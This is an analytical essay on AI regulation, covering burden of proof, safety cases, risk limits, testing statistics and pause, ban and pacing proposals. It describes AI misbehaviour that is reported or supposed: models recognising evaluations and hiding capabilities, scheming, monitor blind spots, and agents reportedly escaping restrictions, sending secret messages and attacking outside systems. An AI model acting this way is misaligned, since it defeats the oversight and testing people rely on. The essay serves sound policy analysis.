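People who agree that developers should assess risks may disagree about who should judge the results. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society. 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and commission outside audits. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment scored an average of 1.9. Notifying a government body before deployment, which is a much smaller step than asking for permission,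 scored only 0.9.

### Drugs, reactors and chemicals

In the United States, a company developing a drug goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice. Before testing the drug on people, it submits laboratory and animal data with a plan for the trial, and it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. After the trials, it submits the results, the manufacturing details and a proposed label. The FDA decides whether the drug is safe for its labelled use and whether there is "substantial evidence" that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agency lists the deficiencies, and the drug stays off the market unless the company can remedy them. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill but would refuse a headache pill with the same side effects.

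Nuclear regulators review a reactor's safety before anyone builds it. Under the traditional American procedure, a company applies for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, each time submitting a safety analysis of the site, the design, the possible accidents and the systems that would contain them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public. If the application has gaps, the company gets no licence. In January 2022, the Commission denied an application from the start-up Oklo because it lacked enough information about potential accidents and safety systems, but left the company free to apply again.

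The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is less strict than its slogan, "no data, no market", suggests. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties, hazards and uses. The agency checks that every dossier is complete but examines only some of them in depth, and registration does not mean the agency has found the substance safe. If the data are inconclusive, the agency can demand more studies, but the company can generally keep selling in the meantime. Authorities who want to restrict the substance must show that its risk is unacceptable.

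REACH shifts much more of the burden of proof onto companies for a list of especially dangerous substances, including some that cause cancer. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The use has to stop unless the European Commission authorises it.

Regulating AI "like medicines" would be very different from regulating it "like chemicals". For most chemicals, companies only have to produce evidence, whereas drug and reactor companies must also persuade a regulator that the evidence is good enough.

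### Proposals for advanced AI

*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that AI regulation should follow mature high-risk industries, where developers and manufacturers already have the burden of proof. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, likewise told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before release (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He conceded that "safe" is "too general and ill-defined" a requirement. As a minimum, he wanted proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself onto other computers or revealing classified information. Red lines are easier to define than safety, but it may be just as hard to prove that a model will never cross one.

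Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants an approval system modelled on the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 also combines an approval process with a ban. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and that independent examiners work inside AI companies. Its supporters compare this to the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

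Other proposals would apply earlier. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes requiring companies to pass safety evaluations before "critical experiments", so a developer might need approval even to create a system.

The AI company Anthropic has drafted a bill that appears to leave the burden of proof with the government. Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics complain this lets technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Neely replies that a threshold for blocking releases does not make smaller harms acceptable, and thinks details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" will matter more. If the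 department had to prove its case, it would probably lose whenever the danger was deeply uncertain.

### Safety cases

Many of these proposals would need a standard way for developers to present evidence. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries, including healthcare and high-rise building, have since adopted it. The developer divides its main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as a test or a calculation. Reviewers can challenge any step. The method suits a field without standard tests because developers can choose how to make their case.

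An AI developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is aligned, meaning roughly that it has no harmful aims. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, could not cause severe harm in any of Google's internal deployments. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that customers who acquire the model do not get Google's oversight. According to the paper, there was no known safety case showing that a model would be harmless wherever it is used because it is aligned. That is a serious gap for AGI, because arguments from inability stop working as models improve, and people may find it hard to control a system more capable than themselves.

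Someone also has to judge the developer's safety argument. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, cites an international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, with society's values determining what is tolerable. In practice, he argues, AI developers decide this themselves, even where the law requires them to publish their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that agreed its safeguards must be proven effective before deployment, but whose framework contained no such proof and did not mention outside verification.

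### How much risk would be acceptable

Some older industries have numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing in US aviation should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

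Russell has proposed a much stricter limit on the risk of human extinction. In legal testimony reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million per year. He gave a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He later told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level was presumably "zero". No developer could meet a limit of zero.

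*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty under which developers would have to show that the annual risk of losing control of a model is below a set limit, for example 0.002% (1 in 50,000). That limit is 2,000 times Russell's figure for extinction, although people could conceivably survive losing control of a system.

These proposals borrow from nuclear power but give different figures for the risk that society accepts there. The treaty proposal puts it at 1 in 50,000 per year. Russell's figure for a meltdown is 1 in a million in Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* and 1 in ten million in the 2025 interview. Part of the difference may be that the figures refer to different kinds of accident, since a reactor's core can be damaged without releasing much radiation. A law would therefore have to specify the kind of accident as well as its acceptable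 probability.

It would also have to specify a time period. The 2025 interview quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, without giving a time period. Spread evenly over a century, that would be 0.25% per year, which is 250,000 times Russell's limit. Anyone who believes such estimates can reject current plans without settling the exact limit. But the estimates are personal judgements, and Russell testified that he did not know where the widely quoted ones come from.

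AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. A common test is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes that phrase as too imprecise to enforce consistently. Some companies also compare a new model's risk with that of an earlier or competing model, which lets small increases add up from one release to the next.

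### How many tests a developer would need

Suppose a regulator sets a limit and a developer tries to meet it by testing. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

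The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. Running 300,000 trials is affordable if each is a short question to a chatbot, but it costs $300 million if each is a week of autonomous work at $1,000.

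Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may not be low enough. At that rate, a model that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. The numerical limits described above are stricter than 1 in 100,000.

| Limit | Source | Experience without a failure needed to show it by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: 1 in 50,000 per year | *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* | 150,000 years |
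| Death, "broadly acceptable" level: 1 in a million per plant-year | British nuclear industry | 3 million plant-years |
| Extinction: 1 in 100 million per year | Russell's testimony | 300 million years |
| Failure preventing safe flight and landing: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | US aviation | 3 billion flight-hours |

Aircraft makers estimate the failure rates of parts and combine them, rather than flying prototypes for three billion hours. If an aircraft crashes only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can show this with a few hundred thousand hours of tests on each system.

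A developer could try something similar by having a second model monitor the first. But the two may have similar training and the same blind spots, and copies of one model share all their defects, as Singhal notes. If a shared flaw makes both fail together once in a million tasks, a calculation that assumes independent failures will greatly underestimate the risk.

### When a model recognises the test

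The 3/n rule is also valid only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did not, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model could behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to. In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, that some models showed signs of recognising when they were being evaluated.

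A model that recognises a test may behave the same way elsewhere, but the developer has to show this, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Suppose a model passes 300,000 tests, recognises 90% of them, and always behaves well on those it recognises. Only the other 30,000 tests provide evidence of its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, its perfect record is compatible with any failure rate in real use.

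Testers may not know which tests the model recognised, since its output need not show this. They can make tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings, or look at records of real use, but most of those records arrive after the regulator has had to decide. The most important situations are also the hardest to imitate. A tester cannot safely give a very capable model a real opportunity to take control.

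### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Regulators of drugs and reactors require acceptable risk, not zero risk. People sometimes object that nobody can prove an AI system safe, but that objection applies only to a zero-risk standard.

A stronger objection is that regulators have established ways to assess drugs and reactors but none for AGI. If no available evidence could meet the standard, requiring proof of safety is in effect a ban. According to *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of one of his talks, Russell describes companies as arguing that they should not face any requirement on risk because they do not know how to comply with one. He answers that this argument would be poorly received for nuclear power. He is right that not understanding a danger is a poor reason for an exemption, but the requirement is still just as hard to meet. Russell himself testified that it is very difficult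 to put a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction.

A burden of proof can work without a measured probability of accidents, provided that regulators and engineers agree on what makes a design adequate. American officials began licensing commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, for example, but the first comprehensive study of the probability of reactor accidents did not appear until 1975. In the meantime, regulators relied on cautious design rules, such as requiring a containment structure that could withstand the worst accident they considered credible.

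For a model with limited abilities, an adequate containment design might include restricted access to other systems, human review of important actions and a reliable way to shut the model down. Nuclear reactor engineers understood the physics of what they were containing, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave, or a way to test a containment system against one.

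Developers could probably meet the burden of proof for some models and uses. But no known method could show that AGI meets a risk limit of 1 in 100 million per year, so for now such a rule would stop its development indefinitely. Russell told Handelsblatt that a public letter he had signed about AGI did not demand a ban. He wanted AGI to wait until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. For a company that cannot find out what evidence would be enough, that condition differs little from a ban. A regulator who cannot describe an application that would succeed should admit that the rule is a prohibition and defend it as one.

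Requiring developers to prove safety could also encourage the missing research on making AI predictable and controllable. Russell expects developers to do more of this work if approval depends on it. It is uncertain whether the work can succeed without access to more capable models.

### What the developer would have to file

A developer that wants its model to run a successor's training would have to apply for approval before the run begins. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI regulation and doubts that anyone can define recursive self-improvement clearly enough to ban it. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Suppose a government regulator does both.

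The developer would have to state which decisions the model may make, which computers it can reach, and how engineers could stop the run and undo its changes. The developer's main claim might be that engineers would find and correct any serious flaw in the successor before it could do harm. To support this, the developer could submit the results of sabotage tests, with an estimate of how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It could also plant flaws in earlier training runs and report how many the engineers caught. A weekly summary would be very weak evidence that engineers catch enough flaws.

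Random checks would help, but the 3/n rule limits what they can show. Suppose the model makes 50,000 changes during the run, and engineers examine 3,000 of them at random and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 changes are flawed, so roughly 50 could still be flawed. One of those could affect how the model grades its successor. The calculation also assumes that the engineers would recognise a flaw when they saw it, which becomes less likely as the model's work gets harder to follow.

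If the developer cannot make its case, the regulator refuses and the model does not run the training. The developer could still train the successor with its own engineers in charge. It could also apply again for a narrower arrangement, in which the model only proposes changes and engineers approve each one before it takes effect. That would be easier to defend, because the argument would depend less on the model's aims and more on the engineers' review. But the review would take up much of the time the developer had hoped to save.

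## What pause, moratorium and ban proposals would require

A pause, moratorium or ban requires developers to stop regardless of the evidence they can offer, whereas an approval rule stops only those who fail to make their case. A pause is a short stop, a moratorium lasts until stated conditions hold, and a ban has no planned end, although campaigners and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Anyone drafting one has to settle what stops, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts, what ends it and who enforces it. The best-known proposals are mostly clear about what should stop but vague about at least one of the other points.

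### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. They wanted laboratories to pause voluntarily and verifiably, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

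The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, so that safety protocols could be developed to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and six months was very little time to meet it. The letter did not specify what should happen if the protocols were still unfinished by then. Its threshold was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computation was used to train it, so another laboratory could not be sure whether its next model would be more powerful.

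No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on OpenAI's work. Elon Musk founded a competitor, xAI, that year, and Google released its first Gemini models in December. Governments imposed no moratorium, though the British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November.

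Some companies promised to stop under certain conditions, but they would judge for themselves whether those conditions had been met. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, and similar promises that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

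In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is a moratorium, because it has conditions for ending but no date. It covers less than the 2023 letter did, since a developer could keep training larger models, and could build AGI, as long as the result was not superintelligence.

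The two conditions are necessary, but the signatories did not say that they would be sufficient, or who would decide when a consensus exists. If 80% of researchers in a survey thought superintelligence could be controlled, many people would call that a consensus, but the other 20% might include most of those who had studied loss of control closely. Public buy-in is a different kind of condition, since people could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, simply because they did not want to live alongside one. The European Commission's guidelines also allow for such a rejection, because they treat the acceptable level of risk as a political choice.

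The statement contained no measurable limit and named no enforcer. In 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations called for a global moratorium. Any government that wanted to act on that call would need a measurable limit and a body to enforce it.

### Limits on computation, chips and research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in early 2023, so the limit is roughly a twentieth of that amount. People could keep using existing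 models, but developers could not train new ones at a similar scale.

To enforce this, the coalition would track the specialised chips that AI training needs. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022) and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. A cluster that small matters because it could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, although 10²⁴ would take about five years. These rough estimates assume that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second across 16 chips.

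The drafters also wanted to restrict research, because a limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. To hold ability constant, a limit that starts at T must fall after t years to

T / gᵗ

If g is 3, the limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 10²² in a little over four years. A run small enough to need no monitoring in year five could produce a model that the agreement prohibited in year one, and 16 chips could complete it in under three weeks. The coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds, but it would have to keep doing so. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

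The restriction on research is the most intrusive part of the agreement. Large clusters of chips are expensive and draw a lot of power, whereas a researcher can work out a better training method with very little equipment. But without this restriction, the limit on computation would mostly just delay superintelligence. The drafters thought their terms would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted them at once, but acknowledged that later advances could undermine them and that the political will did not exist. The agreement would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, a condition the drafters did not quantify.

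### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed proposal for a national law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval system that would follow the pause.

Sanders's proposed ban covers building and deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is easier to meet than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires *greatly* better performance at *nearly all* tasks. A system slightly better than people at 60% of tasks would seem to meet it. The second test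 doesn't require broad ability, so it could apply to a narrower system that was extremely good at designing pathogens, for example.

The bill also prohibits systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

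The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is ten times the limit in the draft international agreement, but about half the number estimated for GPT-4. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

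The pause would end once officials had filled the regulator's posts and published its rules, whether or not advanced AI had become any safer. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the posts empty, or end it quickly with lenient rules. An earlier bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has a similar weakness. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, so the halt would end with a vote. Developers could also still train larger models in their existing data centres by letting training run for longer.

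Violators of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to do business. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also pursue agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching them. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry objected to this.

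The sponsors argue that AI companies are already losing control of their systems. Their main example is an incident that became public in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is better evidence than a hypothetical threat, and it would probably satisfy most versions of the precautionary principle that require some scientific basis for concern. But it is evidence that current systems escape supervision, and a reader can accept it without agreeing that a permanent ban is the right response.

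Some people in the industry support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Cappelletti also reports that the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

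Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill but accepts much of what is in it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus 2026), he favours a federal AI agency and says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people know more about regulating and aligning AI. He rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. The objection to permanence is also persuasive on precautionary grounds, because a rule that responds to uncertainty should allow for that uncertainty being resolved. Congress could repeal the ban, but the bill contains no guidance on what evidence should lead it to do so.

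### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

A ban needs a definition that separates what it prohibits from what it permits. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar first defined superintelligence to include systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which covered AGI as well. The definition may therefore have covered GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

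Brockman had a commercial reason to describe Astra generously, and without an agreed test for AGI nobody could show that he was wrong. The bill as introduced requires a system to *exceed* human performance, which on paper would still allow AGI. In practice, much depends on which humans the court uses for comparison. A model might do better than the average office worker at 80% of a thousand cognitive tasks, and better than the best specialist at 30% of them. It would be superintelligent compared with the office worker but not with the specialists. The choice of tasks would also matter, since a list with many programming tasks would give a different result from one with many childcare tasks.

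In Reason, Schlangen focuses on the precursor traits, which are probably the bigger problem. He points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both as precursor traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories have already developed.

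A rule covering systems that can "automate" or "greatly" accelerate AI research leaves room for dispute about which systems it covers. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that a system that can "automate" the process is covered whatever the speed. "Automate" is also a matter of degree. A program that completes a line of code automates a small part of AI research, and a model that plans, runs and interprets every experiment automates nearly all of it. A court might read the word narrowly enough to exclude code completion, but a company deciding whether to build a system between these extremes would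 have to guess whether it was covered.

Misjudging whether a model has a prohibited trait could be a crime, because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who deployed a new model after testers reported a fair chance that it could deceive people might therefore be liable, even if nobody had intended to build a deceptive system. Because the prohibition also covers possession, it could conceivably apply to a university that had downloaded a model with one of the traits.

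The sponsors do not seem to regard this breadth as a mistake. They cite the abilities of current models as the reason to act, and Sanders has said that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products even more advanced. Casar responds to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he is enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. He tells people who would rather rely on companies' voluntary commitments that letting firms set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

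Those replies support regulating the most capable models but do not explain how a chartered company could build one without breaking the ban. The ban on precursor traits would outlast the pause, so the department could approve only advanced models with none of the six traits. The 3 September summary suggests that developers could remove dangerous capabilities, but finding a security flaw in order to fix it takes largely the same skills as exploiting it. Programming skill is likewise useful to both hospitals and AI laboratories. Removing enough capabilities to comply with the ban might leave a model that few customers wanted.

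Part of the difficulty is that the bill prohibits systems for what they can do, rather than prohibiting conduct. If a developer had a model able to run the training of its successor, a rule about conduct would let the developer keep the model and sell access to it, provided that engineers stayed in charge of training. The bill would make it illegal to possess the model at all. One advantage of the bill's approach is that a regulator would not have to discover a company secretly using the model to train a successor before that successor exists. But testers would have to establish that a model lacked the ability, and a model that detects a test might hide what it can do.

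In November 2026, Casar called for something narrower, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought could win some Republican support. He said that companies could not continue with it unabated "until we have better control on the situation", which sounds more like a moratorium than a permanent ban. When an interviewer asked how the bill would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but according to Schlangen, that act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The new bill would need a definition, and a rule about conduct would probably be easier to write. For example, Congress could require that a person approve every change to the code that trains a new model above a certain size.

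### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which means coordinating to slow the most advanced development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Development continues under pacing, so nobody has to decide when it is safe to resume.

Other executives also wanted more outside control of AI that month. Cappelletti names Altman, Musk and Amodei as technology leaders at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for more government oversight. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. But an executive can support oversight without agreeing to slow down, and a company that slowed down alone would mainly help its competitors.

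A pause and a slower pace of development solve different problems. Suppose developers produce a new generation of models every four months, but evaluators need six months to examine one properly. After two years, evaluators have examined four of the six generations. A six-month pause would let them examine a fifth, leaving a backlog of one. If development then resumed at the old speed, the backlog would grow by one generation a year, returning to two after the first year.

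Pacing would lengthen the interval between generations. With a new generation every six months, the backlog would stop growing but stay at two generations. With one every eight months, the evaluators would catch up after four years. A government that wanted quicker results could pause development for a year to clear the backlog, then allow a new generation every six months. If each generation took longer to examine than the last, which seems likely, the interval would have to keep growing.

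The example counts generations because they are easy to count, but a real agreement would need a better measure. Developers could space out public releases while continuing at full speed internally, and a rule about computation would miss improvements in algorithms. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator with access to a company can at least try to measure the speed of progress directly. Companies and governments would still have to agree on the maximum acceptable speed.

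Pacing also does little about a model that turns out to be dangerous. If evaluators found that a new model could escape human control, a longer wait before the next generation would not make that model safer. A pacing policy therefore still needs a capability threshold at which development stops.

### Which proposals require proof before work resumes

The table sets out the proposals by their main features, with duration and ending together.

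| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | How long, and what ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of the largest models | More power than GPT-4 | At least six months, for writing safety protocols | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not defined | At least until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
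| Draft international agreement | Large training runs and some research | More than 10²⁴ operations, or research of a prohibited kind | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Member states, by monitoring chips |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | Meeting either definition | Permanent, unless Congress repeals it | New department and the courts |
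| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Development of advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations | Until the department has staff and rules | New department and the courts |
| Data centre bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | The bill becoming law | Until Congress passes an AI safety law | Federal government |
| Pacing | Nothing, but development slows | Progress outrunning oversight | Open-ended | Developers in coordination, perhaps with governments |

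A proposal is strictly precautionary if development stays stopped while the evidence is inconclusive and resumes only when somebody has shown that it is safe enough. The 2025 statement and the draft international agreement both fit, though the agreement is also partly adaptive because its technical body can revise the thresholds. The 2023 letter comes close because it demanded proof of safety to a very high standard, but it specified the length of the pause only as a minimum number of months, so a laboratory could have resumed once those months had passed.

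The bill's permanent ban is stricter than placing the burden of proof on developers, because even a developer with excellent evidence of safety would have nobody to submit it to. The pause and the data centre bill are closer to anticipatory regulation, because their purpose is to get institutions and rules in place before more capable systems arrive. Pacing is mostly adaptive, since the right speed depends on how well oversight is keeping up and would need regular revision. Britain's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes introduced in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025, is a milder form of anticipatory regulation. It would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators and watch for new developments, but it would not stop any AI work.

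The approvals that would follow the American pause are harder to classify, because the department would write the rules. The system would resemble medicine licensing if companies had to persuade officials that a model was acceptably safe, but would be closer to European chemical registration if they only had to file a complete plan and test results.

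## The anticipatory position: setting rules before the capability arrives

Supporters of anticipatory regulation want governments to decide before an emergency which AI developments would call for intervention, and to have the experts, legal powers and triggers ready. They do not want governments to halt AI development now. A developer may carry on until it reaches a trigger.

An episode in June 2026 is probably the best argument for this position. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, three days after the company released one of them to the public. Officials were worried about a method of bypassing the released model's safeguards. They had no law designed for halting an AI model, so they issued the order as an export control, which distinguishes users by nationality. Anthropic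 could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. The government had evidently been able to stop the models, but it lacked a power suited to the problem, with a published standard of evidence and a procedure for lifting the order. Such powers are rare. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained when a stopped system could resume.

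### Guston, Nesta and the OECD

The political scientist David Guston and his colleagues at Arizona State University developed the idea of anticipatory governance in the 2000s, while studying nanotechnology. Guston used the term to mean a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies while people can still change them. It combines foresight, engagement and integration. Engagement means involving the public early, as the group did in 2008, when citizen panels at six American sites discussed technologies for enhancing human abilities. Integration means placing social scientists in laboratories with the researchers, so that questions about consequences come up while the design can still change.

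Nesta, a British innovation foundation, applied similar ideas to regulators in 2019. It wanted them to look ahead, involve outsiders, experiment, and judge rules by their outcomes. The OECD's 2024 framework for emerging technologies has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, public and stakeholder engagement, agile regulation, and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes foresight and technology assessment.

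None of this was designed mainly to prevent catastrophes. Nesta and the OECD were at least as interested in helping useful technologies reach the market. For AGI, Guston's integration may be the most valuable part, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

Ahern writes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that a handful of countries have had anticipatory methods in place for years, while many others that advertise "agile" governance are only starting. Elsewhere, officials typically hear about a technology once it is on the market or ready for it. Ahern also warns that foresight wastes resources if nobody acts on it, which is a good reason to connect it to legal powers.

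### From a scenario to a legal power

Officials usually begin with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change in research papers, incident reports and conversations with specialists. Suppose they notice several reports of AI agents escaping test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

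The next step is to write scenarios that differ in whatever is most uncertain. In one, the agents stay on the developer's computers. In a worse one, they use stolen passwords to rent servers from three cloud companies and attack a hospital network, and the developer doesn't realise the agents are its own.

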